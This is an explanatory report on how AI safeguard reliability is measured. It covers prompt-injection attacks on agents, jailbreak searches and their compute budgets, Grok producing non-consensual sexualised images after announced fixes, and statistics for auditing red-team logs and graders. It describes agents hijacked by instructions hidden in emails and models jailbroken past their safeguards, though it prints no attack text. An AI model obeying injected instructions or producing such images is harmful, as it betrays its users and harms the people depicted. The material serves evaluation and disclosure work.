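An adaptive attacker usually makes several attempts, so a higher success rate could come from the adaptation or from the extra tries. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, separated these two effects. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or a calendar entry. An attack succeeds if the agent does something the user never asked for, such as sending a summary to the attacker.

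Across 96 scenarios, retrying an attack raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting the attacking model revise its text after each failure added another 8.3 points. The 95 percent interval for that second gain runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21, so the experiment does not establish that adaptation helped. By these point estimates, retrying accounts for about 62 percent of the total improvement. Researchers who compared one fixed attack with several adaptive ones would have attributed all of it to adaptation.

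The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the attacker. Dingeto and Leeney say that when a target consistently refused to act, the attacker mostly reworded the same attack. Human experts can switch to a different approach, so they may gain much more from adapting.

Cisco's researchers tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent in conversations. For GPT-5.4 it rose from the low single digits to nearly 25 percent, and for Anthropic's models from a similar level to between 11 and 16 percent.

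Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversation than with single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all the models in conversation, about 8 percent. Adaptation alone should not make an attacker less successful, because an adaptive attacker could always begin with the best single prompt. The two tests probably differed in other respects, such as the opening prompts, so the rises for the other models may not be due entirely to adaptation. The ranking of the models still depended heavily on which test Cisco used.

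### Counting attempts and cost

An attack success rate does not measure how hard the attacker had to work. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a jailbreak counts the same whether it succeeds on the first query or on the last one the budget allows. The paper proposes giving each success a score that shrinks as the number of steps grows, with failures scoring zero. However, the designer of the score has to choose how quickly it shrinks, and a regulator cannot directly infer from it how long a safeguard will hold.

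The average number of attempts before a success is easier to understand, but it can mislead if it leaves out failed attacks. In AgentRedBench, successful attacks took an average of 1.67 attempts, out of a maximum of five. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, attacks succeeded in about 32 percent of 215 scenarios. If those successes also averaged 1.67 attempts and every failure used all five, the attacker made about 12 attempts per success. A stronger safeguard could lower the average for successful attacks by stopping all except those that work on the first attempt.

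Comparing attacks fairly also requires giving them equal budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations use the same requests and graders but let each attack keep its original search settings. One attack may then look better than another because it queries the target many more times. The paper compares attacks under the same limit on calls to the target.

The security company Gray Swan states such a limit in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, the rates per attack would be about 0.16 and 17 percent. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological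 misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with one attempt per request would miss. The company does private evaluations for AI laboratories, but says it funds the public ones itself and controls what they report (Gray Swan, 2026).

Even the number of calls to the target is an incomplete measure of an attack's effort, because the attacker may also run a large model to prepare each call. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore counts the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. It plots the success rate against this total to find the computation needed to reach a chosen success rate and the average risk gained per operation. This puts very different automated attacks on one scale. The measure would be less useful for human attackers, who rely mostly on time and skill, or for an attacker whose main difficulty is replacing banned accounts.

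### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures also doesn't work when a test is too small to contain any. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. If the trend continued, the riskiest of a million queries would have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and repeating that query would soon produce a failure.

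Jones and colleagues report forecasts that reach up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Their forecasts for the single worst query were too low about a third of the time. That may be good enough for ordinary use, but an attacker will be looking for the worst query.

OpenAI uses a different method to forecast failures in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated grader then checked these replies for forbidden content. From the results, OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

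OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the results with what the model had actually written. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, though rarer violations had larger errors. This tests the simulation but not the forecast for a new model, whose users may behave differently. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the procedure. Most of the conversations also come from people who are not attacking the model, so the forecast does not estimate how often jailbreaks succeed.

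### OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks before launching GPT-5.6. It used several search methods and more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, about what 1,000 Nvidia A100 graphics processors would provide in 29 days.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially solved 10.0 percent of the tasks, and 0 percent after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

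A jailbreak that works on 10 percent of tasks would fall far short of FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold, although succeeding at long tasks with tools is harder than getting one harmful answer. The final result of zero successes applies only to that jailbreak, and its strength as evidence depends on the number of tasks. Zero successes in 100 tasks would leave a success rate of up to 3 percent possible, while zero in 1,500 would lower that limit to 0.2 percent.

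A reader can learn little about what the search covered from the hours alone. A long search may send millions of varied prompts or refine a few ideas, and it may use much of its computing to prepare prompts instead of sending them. To judge the search, a reader would need to know how many attempts it made, how many different jailbreaks it found, and whether OpenAI repeated it in full after strengthening the safeguards. If OpenAI did not, most of the 700,000 hours may have been spent testing an earlier version of the system.

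Knowing when OpenAI found each jailbreak would also help. Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of effort uncovers about the same number of new software flaws. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the number OpenAI found between 350,000 and 700,000 hours would roughly predict how many more an attacker might find with another 700,000 hours.

As a positive control, OpenAI could run the search on an earlier version that the UK AI Security Institute had broken. If the search usually found a universal jailbreak there within 10,000 hours, then 700,000 hours without one on the final version would be strong evidence of improvement. If it found none on the earlier version in 700,000 hours, finding none on the final version would be very little evidence of improvement.

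## What happens to safeguards after release

After release, a safeguard faces far more real attackers than any red team can supply, often while the developer is still changing it. Their attacks could be better evidence of its reliability than red-team testing, but many failures go unseen. Red-teamers know which of their attempts worked, whereas a developer learns of a real attacker's success only if a filter flags it or somebody reports it. A month without recorded failures may therefore mean only that nobody noticed the failures that occurred.

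### A month of live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the production version of its classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system judges live traffic without its decisions taking effect. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

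The flag rate measures how much the safeguard would get in users' way, and by that standard 0.05 percent is a large improvement on the 0.38 percent Anthropic had reported for an earlier version. It does not measure how much prohibited output gets through, because the rate can be the same whether the system catches every attack or misses half of them. In a million exchanges, the system would flag about 500. If 20 of the million were real attacks and the system caught them all, the other 480 flags were false alarms. If 1,000 were real attacks and every flag was correct, the system missed 500 of them.

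A safeguard that refuses more traffic is not necessarily stronger. Of the four systems Anthropic compared, the oldest refused the largest share of production traffic, 0.073 percent, but bounty testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at the highest rate.

To count the misses, someone would have to look for prohibited outputs among the 999,500 exchanges that the system did not flag. The stronger classifier cannot currently do this because about 945,000 of those exchanges never reach it. Anthropic's paper gives no miss rate for the month.

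### Testing Grok after each fix

Outsiders can also test a released system, as journalists and campaigners did with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit posted pictures with Grok. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites a sample-based estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying users on about 9 January and announced technical limits on 14 January.

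Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested the chatbot after that announcement. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters findings.

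X and xAI did not say what they had changed between the two rounds. But xAI's lawyers later told the other side in the Amsterdam case that "stringent technical safeguards" against such images of real people had been in place worldwide since at least 20 January. If that date is right, the second round tested those safeguards, and they failed about two-thirds of the time.

The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, which is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 8 percent of the time, and more often if prompts from the same reporter tended to succeed or fail together. But 43 prompts were more than enough to show that the safeguard was unreliable.

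Grok described the request as inappropriate for only seven of the 24 unsuccessful prompts. For others, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different people. A tester who counted all 24 as successes for the safeguard might be including some ordinary malfunctions.

The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined. Grok's answers showed that these prompts could produce the images, so it served as an accidental positive control. None of the prompts asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not cover any filters aimed at those. The Grok chatbot continued to produce images after Grok's public X account had stopped producing them in large numbers.

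### What a court and regulators did with such tests

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X in February 2026. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still produce intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man.

xAI replied that it had repeated the foundation's prompts and that Grok's feature on X refused them. The court did not accept this as enough to remove the doubt. That was sound as a matter of evidence as well as law, because a rerun can fail after a successful attack for several reasons. The model's answers vary, the company may have changed the filter in the meantime, or the rerun may have used a different version of the product. The Amsterdam District Court had itself noticed that the company's description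 of its safeguards covered the website and the feature on X but apparently not the separate app.

The judge also found the companies' statements inconsistent. They said it was impossible to generate child sexual abuse images with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100 percent compliance. They also said they had not tested prompts specifying a child's age because the law forbids such tests. On 26 March the court banned both kinds of image, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, up to €10 million. Because these were preliminary proceedings, the court needed only a reasonable doubt about the safeguards and did not need a failure rate.

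Regulators have been slower. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated), the UK media regulator opened an investigation into X on 12 January and planned to test Grok on X in February and March using accounts that its own researchers controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding. This approach may improve a safeguard without giving the public any measurement of how often it had failed.

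The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle (2026) complains in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports under EU law never assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. A company's field record can look good partly because the company has left out the component that fails.

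Harmful images found online later are weaker evidence about a safeguard than a fresh test. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relays Wired's finding that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website in June. This shows a failure to remove the images, but we can't tell whether the January restrictions failed to prevent users from making them without knowing when they were made.

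### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order was an export-control directive and did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

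Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known. It says that other public models could find them without any bypass. This account comes from a company with an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and the reason it gives for the order is its own inference.

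Anthropic answered partly by citing its red-team record, which contained no universal jailbreak. That record is weak evidence about whether a narrow jailbreak existed, because the testers were looking for universal ones. Suppose 3,000 attempts yield no universal jailbreak but 40 answers to single requests. The rule of three puts the rate of universal jailbreaks below 0.1 percent, while the rate of narrow successes is 1.3 percent. A report that gives only the first figure is accurate but does not help a reader concerned about one particular request. A narrow jailbreak is enough for an attacker who needs only one answer, and an attacker who needs eight could use several narrow jailbreaks.

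The government's discovery, if real, did not contradict Anthropic's claim either. The company had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry was open to narrow jailbreaks. The disagreement is about how much harm this jailbreak allowed. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only the vulnerabilities in the demonstration. Using the jailbreak to find minor flaws does not show that it would fail to find serious ones. Settling that would require testing Fable 5 and the rival models on the same harder targets.

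Anthropic added that nobody had sent it a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is more reassuring if people can easily report such jailbreaks.

### What reporting channels leave out

OpenAI opened a public safety bounty in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the bounty excludes general jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. The bounty covers attacks in which hostile text takes control of an AI agent, but only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. It also excludes problems that are widely known or easy to find.

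A reproducibility threshold has practical advantages. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work. If it works one time in 100, the reviewer needs about 299 tries for a 95 percent chance. Checking a fix takes the same number of tries, so a few reports of rare failures could occupy a whole team. The threshold also screens out people who send in one odd answer that nobody can reproduce, and directs the money to the attacks that are easiest to exploit.

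The number of accepted reports leaves out failures that occur too rarely to meet the threshold for payment. A hijack that works one time in ten does not qualify, yet an attacker who tries it on 1,000 users could expect about 100 successes. A company could keep the threshold and still record the rarer failures if finders included in each report how many attempts they made and how many worked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that many findings never reach a developer in usable form. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both routes are bounties that require researchers to be admitted and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then grades the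 report by criteria that the researcher cannot see. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Developers also have reasons to give a report a low severity grade or leave it unanswered. They like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has seen this system firsthand but has a professional stake in more outside testing.

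Few jailbreaks may be reported because the reporting form discourages people, even if the safeguard is weak. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with no non-disclosure agreement and no pay. An increase in reports would not necessarily mean the safeguard had weakened.

### Proposals for common disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports year-round, publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a waiting period has passed. They also want developers to share jailbreaks with one another, since one technique may work on several companies' models and current agreements leave it unclear whether the researcher who finds it may warn the other companies.

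In the longer term they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

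Google has objected that jailbreaks are not suited to disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the fixes, the published figures would be useful to regulators. A clearinghouse would have to guard its files, though, because a store of unfixed jailbreaks would be valuable to attackers. Its figures would also count only successful jailbreaks, so they could not give a failure rate on their own.

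### When a field record supports a reliability claim

To get a failure rate, a developer needs to know how many attacks the safeguard faced and what share of its failures somebody would have detected. Let n be the number of attacks, p the chance that an attack succeeds and d the chance that a success comes to light. The chance that one attack produces a detected failure is then p × d. If nobody has detected any failures in n independent attacks, the rule of three gives, at 95 percent confidence,

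p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

With 30,000 attacks and perfect detection, the bound is 0.01 percent. It rises to 0.1 percent if only one success in ten is detected, and to 10 percent if only one in 1,000 is. If nobody would ever notice a success, no amount of traffic gives a bound.

The value of n must be the number of attacks, not conversations. Counting only the real attacks that the filters blocked makes n too small, which errs on the side of caution. Counting false alarms as attacks inflates n and makes the safeguards look more reliable than the evidence supports.

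A developer can estimate d by having staff carry out known bypasses from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the people who monitor them. If the monitors catch 20 out of 50, d is about 40 percent, though real attackers may take more trouble to hide. Once some real bypasses have been found, the developer can also estimate the total from the overlap between two independent ways of finding them. Suppose user reports reveal 20 bypasses, an audit of stored conversations reveals 30, and six appear in both. The audit found six of the 20 reported bypasses, or 30 percent. If it found the same share of all bypasses, there were about 100, and about 56 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because obvious cases are likely to turn up in both searches.

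Stored conversations also let a developer search for past uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. Anthropic requires Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days for this kind of work. If it kept the data for only 30 days and learned of a jailbreak 45 days after release, it could not check the first 15 days.

The count also has to come from one version of the safeguard, because applying earlier successes to a changed version requires the kind of argument that reliability engineers make after a fix. According to accounts in the Amsterdam case, Grok's restrictions changed on or around 4, 9, 14 and 20 January. Even a complete record of that month would have combined five configurations, some in use for only about five days.

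Anthropic's shadow deployment came closer to meeting these conditions because it ran a month of real traffic through a single described system. But it lacked a check on the exchanges the system let pass. If reviewers read a random 300,000 of them and found no prohibited output, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contained any, provided they would have recognised it. That would bound the failure rate in ordinary use. To bound the failure rate per attack, they would also need to count how many of the 300,000 were attacks, and there might be only a handful.

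## What test logs record and what an auditor can conclude from them

An auditor who arrives after a red-team campaign has to rely on its test log, the record of what the testers tried, on which version and with what result. The log of the poison campaign lists 3,000 attempts and no successes. Those numbers support a bound on the failure rate only if the grader would have noticed a success, the system stayed the same throughout, and nobody left out a run in which the safeguard failed. The log needs enough detail for the auditor to check all three conditions.

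### What testers already record

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), usually called 29119-3, provides templates for software test documents that any organisation can use. Its test execution log has fields for a unique identifier, the date and time, a description and the impact. A separate incident report records the timing of a problem, its context and who reported it. The standard also separates the actual result, which is what the software did, from the test result, which is whether that counts as a pass. This separation is useful for AI safeguards because an auditor can regrade a model's answer if the log stores it in full beside the grader's verdict.

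Security testers keep similar records. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, tells each tester to keep a step-by-step log of their activities, partly so that an organisation can distinguish its own testers from real intruders.

Red-teamers improvise many of their tests, so a form designed for scripted tests suits them poorly. Jonathan and James Bach developed session-based test management around 2000 for improvised testing. A tester works without interruption for a fixed period, often about 90 minutes, on a short written mission called a charter. The session sheet records the tester's name, the start time, notes, any bugs, and how the time was divided between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. A manager then reviews the sheet with the tester. If AI developers published how their testers'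 time was divided, readers would know how many of the "thousands of hours" in an announcement were spent on attacks.

### What an AI log has to add

A language model's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its version. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the randomness of its word choices and the maximum length of an answer as part of the configuration under test. A short length limit could cut off an answer before it reached the dangerous part, making the safeguard look stronger than it is in a product that allows longer answers. The log should therefore record these settings, the versions of the model and every filter, and the thresholds at which the filters block.

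For each attempt, a test log should record the full transcript and the number of answers the tester requested. Code names are enough to show which attempts came from the same tester, but the auditor also needs to know each tester's experience and level of access. The log should also include the grader's version and instructions, and every run the developer abandoned or excluded, with the reason.

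*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a procedure that saves the prompt, the response, the model identifiers, the settings and a content hash, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits the text. The paper warns that an automated tester sometimes finishes without writing its expected output file. If nothing checks for the file, the next stage skips an entire class of vulnerabilities, and the gap looks exactly like a clean result. The paper's remedy is a few lines of ordinary code that detect the missing file and write an empty record with an explanation.

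An auditor may not be able to reproduce an answer word for word, even when the log records every setting. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to always choose the most likely next word, which should remove randomness. About 6.3 percent of the answers still changed, because small differences in how the computer grouped the calculations could change which of two almost equally likely words ranked first. An auditor can therefore use a rerun to check whether the failure rate is similar, but a few changed answers don't show that the log is false.

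### Kaur's template and nine disclosures

Kaur proposes a 22-field form that developers would complete for each model and each type of harm before citing a clean result. The table groups the fields and shows what the developer in the poison example could enter.

| Fields in the template | Entry for the poison campaign |
|---|---|
| Type of harm and threat model | Instructions for one named poison; attackers like the testers |
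| Procedure | People who adapt their attacks |
| Unit of trial, number of trials, number of successes | Tester; 50; 0 |
| Answers sampled per prompt | One, unless testers resent prompts |
| Correlation between trials, effective sample size | No reduction, if testers worked separately |
| Upper 95% bound, before and after adjusting for clustering | 5.8% per tester for both |
| Smallest difference worth detecting, power, evidence required | Blank unless the developer set them beforehand |
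| Chance of breaking a weak safeguard and a strong one | Blank, because there was no positive control |
| Resulting strength of evidence | Blank for the same reason |
| Similarity to real attacks, results on rewordings and on unfamiliar attacks | Blank |
| Whether failures may be too rare for testing to rule out | The developer's judgment |
| Claim that the test supports | An upper bound |

Kaur says that developers already hold most of the data needed to complete the form. That seems optimistic for the entry on the chance of breaking a weak safeguard, because a developer can learn that chance only by running repeated campaigns against a positive control. The form also lacks fields for filter versions, grader error and excluded runs, so a developer could fill it in accurately and still leave out something that would change the conclusion.

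Current disclosures contain much less. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harmful-output rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how closely the trials were related. The 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 can't be used as the number of trials because they measure computing time.

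### Prompts, answers and conversations

Of the nine documents that Kaur reviewed, only Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 appears to give both a count and a total, 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so an auditor can calculate several different rates from the same record.

The model failed on four prompts, or 1.2 percent of those tested. The share of responses that were bad is uncertain. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 bad responses out of 1,640 in total, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. An attacker would care most about the worst prompt, for which about half of the responses were bad. Someone who sent that prompt five times would have about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one bad response.

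Taking five samples per prompt also made failures easier to find. If each of the four prompts had a one in five chance of producing a bad response, a test with one response per prompt would have missed all four about 41 percent of the time. The card would then have reported no failures in 328 prompts, even though the model was the same.

If each of the 3,000 attempts in the poison log was a conversation in which the model wrote ten answers, the model had 30,000 opportunities to give the instructions. Treating each conversation as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent per conversation, while treating each answer as independent gives 0.01 percent per answer. The second bound is ten times lower, but it comes from the same log and is less defensible because answers within a conversation depend on one another.

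### How grader errors change the bound

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. If a grader with sensitivity s flags nothing in n independent attempts, the failure rate is at most about 3/(n × s). The chance of detecting a failure in live traffic changes the bound in the same way.

With 3,000 attempts and a perfect grader, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the grader catches only 20 percent of real failures, the bound rises to 0.5 percent. At a 0.5 percent failure rate, the log would contain about 15 successful attacks, and the grader would flag three on average and have a 5 percent chance of flagging none.

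The grader's sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the developer gives the grader 50 outputs known to be harmful and it flags 10, the estimate is 20 percent, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 11 percent, which would raise the bound to 0.9 percent.

A grader with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 attempts. If a log contains no flags, either the grader almost never raises false alarms or somebody dismissed the flags and left them out. An auditor needs to see the dismissed flags because reviewers can dismiss real failures by mistake. If the grader catches 80 percent of real failures and reviewers uphold 90 percent of those, the combined sensitivity is 72 percent and the bound is 0.14 percent.

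Red-teaming logs can contain many false alarms. Noumi and colleagues describe a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that graders that look for set phrases catch about 90 percent of successes but also flag about 30 percent of harmless answers. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a grader would flag 330 answers, but only 45 of them would be real successes. They recommend sending the flagged answers to a second judge. A judge with 85 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false-positive rate would remove about 256 of the 285 false alarms if the two graders' errors were independent.

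But the second judge would also reject about seven of the 45 real successes. That may be worthwhile for a developer who wants a manageable list of jailbreaks to fix. When the log is clean, though, adding the second judge weakens what an auditor can conclude, because it lowers the combined sensitivity from 90 to 76.5 percent and so raises the upper bound from about 0.11 to 0.13 percent.

To measure their automated grader's error rate, Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person, who was also an author of the paper, label 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. This person considered 494 harmful, and the grader had flagged 342 of those, or 69 percent. Its sensitivity on ordinary responses was probably higher, since the researchers deliberately chose many responses that had proved difficult for the grader. The grader also gave different verdicts on 4.7 percent of 6,474 pairs of identical calls.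 Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore had it judge each response five times, used the majority verdict and stored all five votes.

### Answers that nobody graded

Graders sometimes refuse to grade a response. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded 240 such refusals among 8,003 responses sent for grading. A second grader, from another developer, judged 167 of those 240 responses to be successful attacks. Counting every refusal as a success for the safeguard would have lowered the main attack's measured success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most of the defences.

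In its public demonstration, Anthropic found that the grader had refused about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on one question. It estimated that 0.26 percent of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most participants resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had passed every question except the last. A clean log is more sensitive to such errors than a contest with a few winners, because one changed verdict is enough to end the clean record. In the poison log, 0.26 percent would be about eight changed verdicts.

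Noumi and colleagues explain why ungraded answers may contain more successful attacks than graded ones. A provider may block an answer because it is harmful, or an attack may produce a partial answer that the grader can't classify. They found that red-teaming tools often record such cases as failed attacks, which makes the system look safer than it is. They propose three verdicts instead of two: confirmed, rejected and unscoreable.

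If the poison grader had refused to judge 90 of the 3,000 answers, or 3 percent, a cautious auditor could count all 90 as successes until someone had read them. The upper bound would then be about 3.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Having people read 90 answers takes much less work than collecting enough new attempts to make up for that uncertainty.

### Comparing two logs

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid, even when the arithmetic is right. To measure the same thing, the tests must use the same definition of success, the same mix of harmful requests and the same conditions for the attacker. Success after one try on one system cannot be validly compared with success after 50 tries on another, however large the samples. The same is true of two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another.

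The measurements also have to be valid, meaning the grader's verdicts must track the kind of harm the test is about. As an extreme example, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining unsafe answers as those containing the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply this rule consistently, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the same grader scores both, because the grader may miss more of one system's failures. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 10 percent of attempts, but the second system's harmful answers tend to be in code. If the grader catches 90 percent of the first system's harmful answers and 45 percent of the second's, the reported failure rates will be 9 and 4.5 percent. A developer could then announce that the second safeguard had halved the failure rate, when it had only made failures harder to recognise.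 An auditor can check for this by measuring the grader's sensitivity separately on each system's outputs.

### When the log is one of several

A complete and accurate log can still mislead if the developer chose it from several. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 percent of attempts. A run of 299 independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of recording no failures, and an auditor who saw only that run would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 percent. If the developer makes 20 runs of this length and publishes one without failures whenever there is one, the chance of misleading the auditor rises to 64 percent.

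All 20 runs together would contain about 60 successes in 5,980 attempts, so an auditor with every log would correctly estimate the failure rate at about 1 percent. An auditor with only the published log could still correct the bound from that run, but only if they knew that there had been 20 runs. They would calculate the failure rate at which the best of 20 runs has only a 5 percent chance of being clean. That rate is about 2 percent, twice the bound from the published run alone.

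Even an honest developer can report a skewed selection of runs. It may have good reasons to exclude a run, such as a filter that somebody forgot to switch on or a tester who broke the rules. But people tend to investigate successful attacks more closely than failed ones. If a developer checks every successful attack for a fault in the test but no failed ones, it will exclude successful attacks more often, even if every exclusion is justified. Anthropic excluded the apparent universal jailbreak in its first bounty because it came from a software bug, but it published the exclusion and the reason, so readers could disagree.

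### Making omissions and errors visible

Kaur recommends registering a test before anyone decides whether to deploy the model. The developer would publish the types of harm, the failure rate it wants to detect, how it will choose the test prompts and what result would satisfy it. The registration should also number each planned run and state its length, which would expose selective reporting because anyone could see which runs had no result.

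An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter or delete old ones. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so an entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. This protects only what somebody has entered. A developer could run a separate campaign without logging it, so the auditor should also compare the log with server records of all requests from the test accounts and ask whether staff used other accounts.

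The developer or auditor can test the grader by mixing known failures into the ordinary outputs. If they plant 59 failures and the grader catches them all, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Some of the planted failures should be disguised. Anthropic found that some submissions its grader had refused would have passed if the grading had included extra steps to decode the output and used a model less inclined to refuse.

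Rereading a random sample of transcripts can also catch grading errors, but it is unlikely to catch rare ones unless the sample is large. If the poison log contained 30 successes that the grader had missed, reading about 285 transcripts would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it contained only three, the auditor would need to read about 1,900. Reading all 3,000 at three minutes each would take 150 hours, a modest amount of work for a safeguard against serious harm. The AI Security Institute has released an open-source tool, Transect, that can speed this up by helping evaluators find the parts of a long record that need close attention and check their interpretation against the transcript.

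An independent team can also rerun the old prompts to check the recorded result, and try new attacks to test the safeguard further.

### GPT-5.5 and the version that nobody outside could check

A log is evidence about the version tested, and developers often change a safeguard after testers break it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported that the universal jailbreak the Institute had found in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the Institute from verifying whether the final configuration worked.

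The card also reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from OpenAI's separate campaigns with external red-teamers. Even an auditor who fully accepted this would lack outside evidence of how the launch configuration would withstand a new attack, because the Institute's record shows the failure of an earlier version and OpenAI's shows only that the launch configuration stops attacks the company already knew about.

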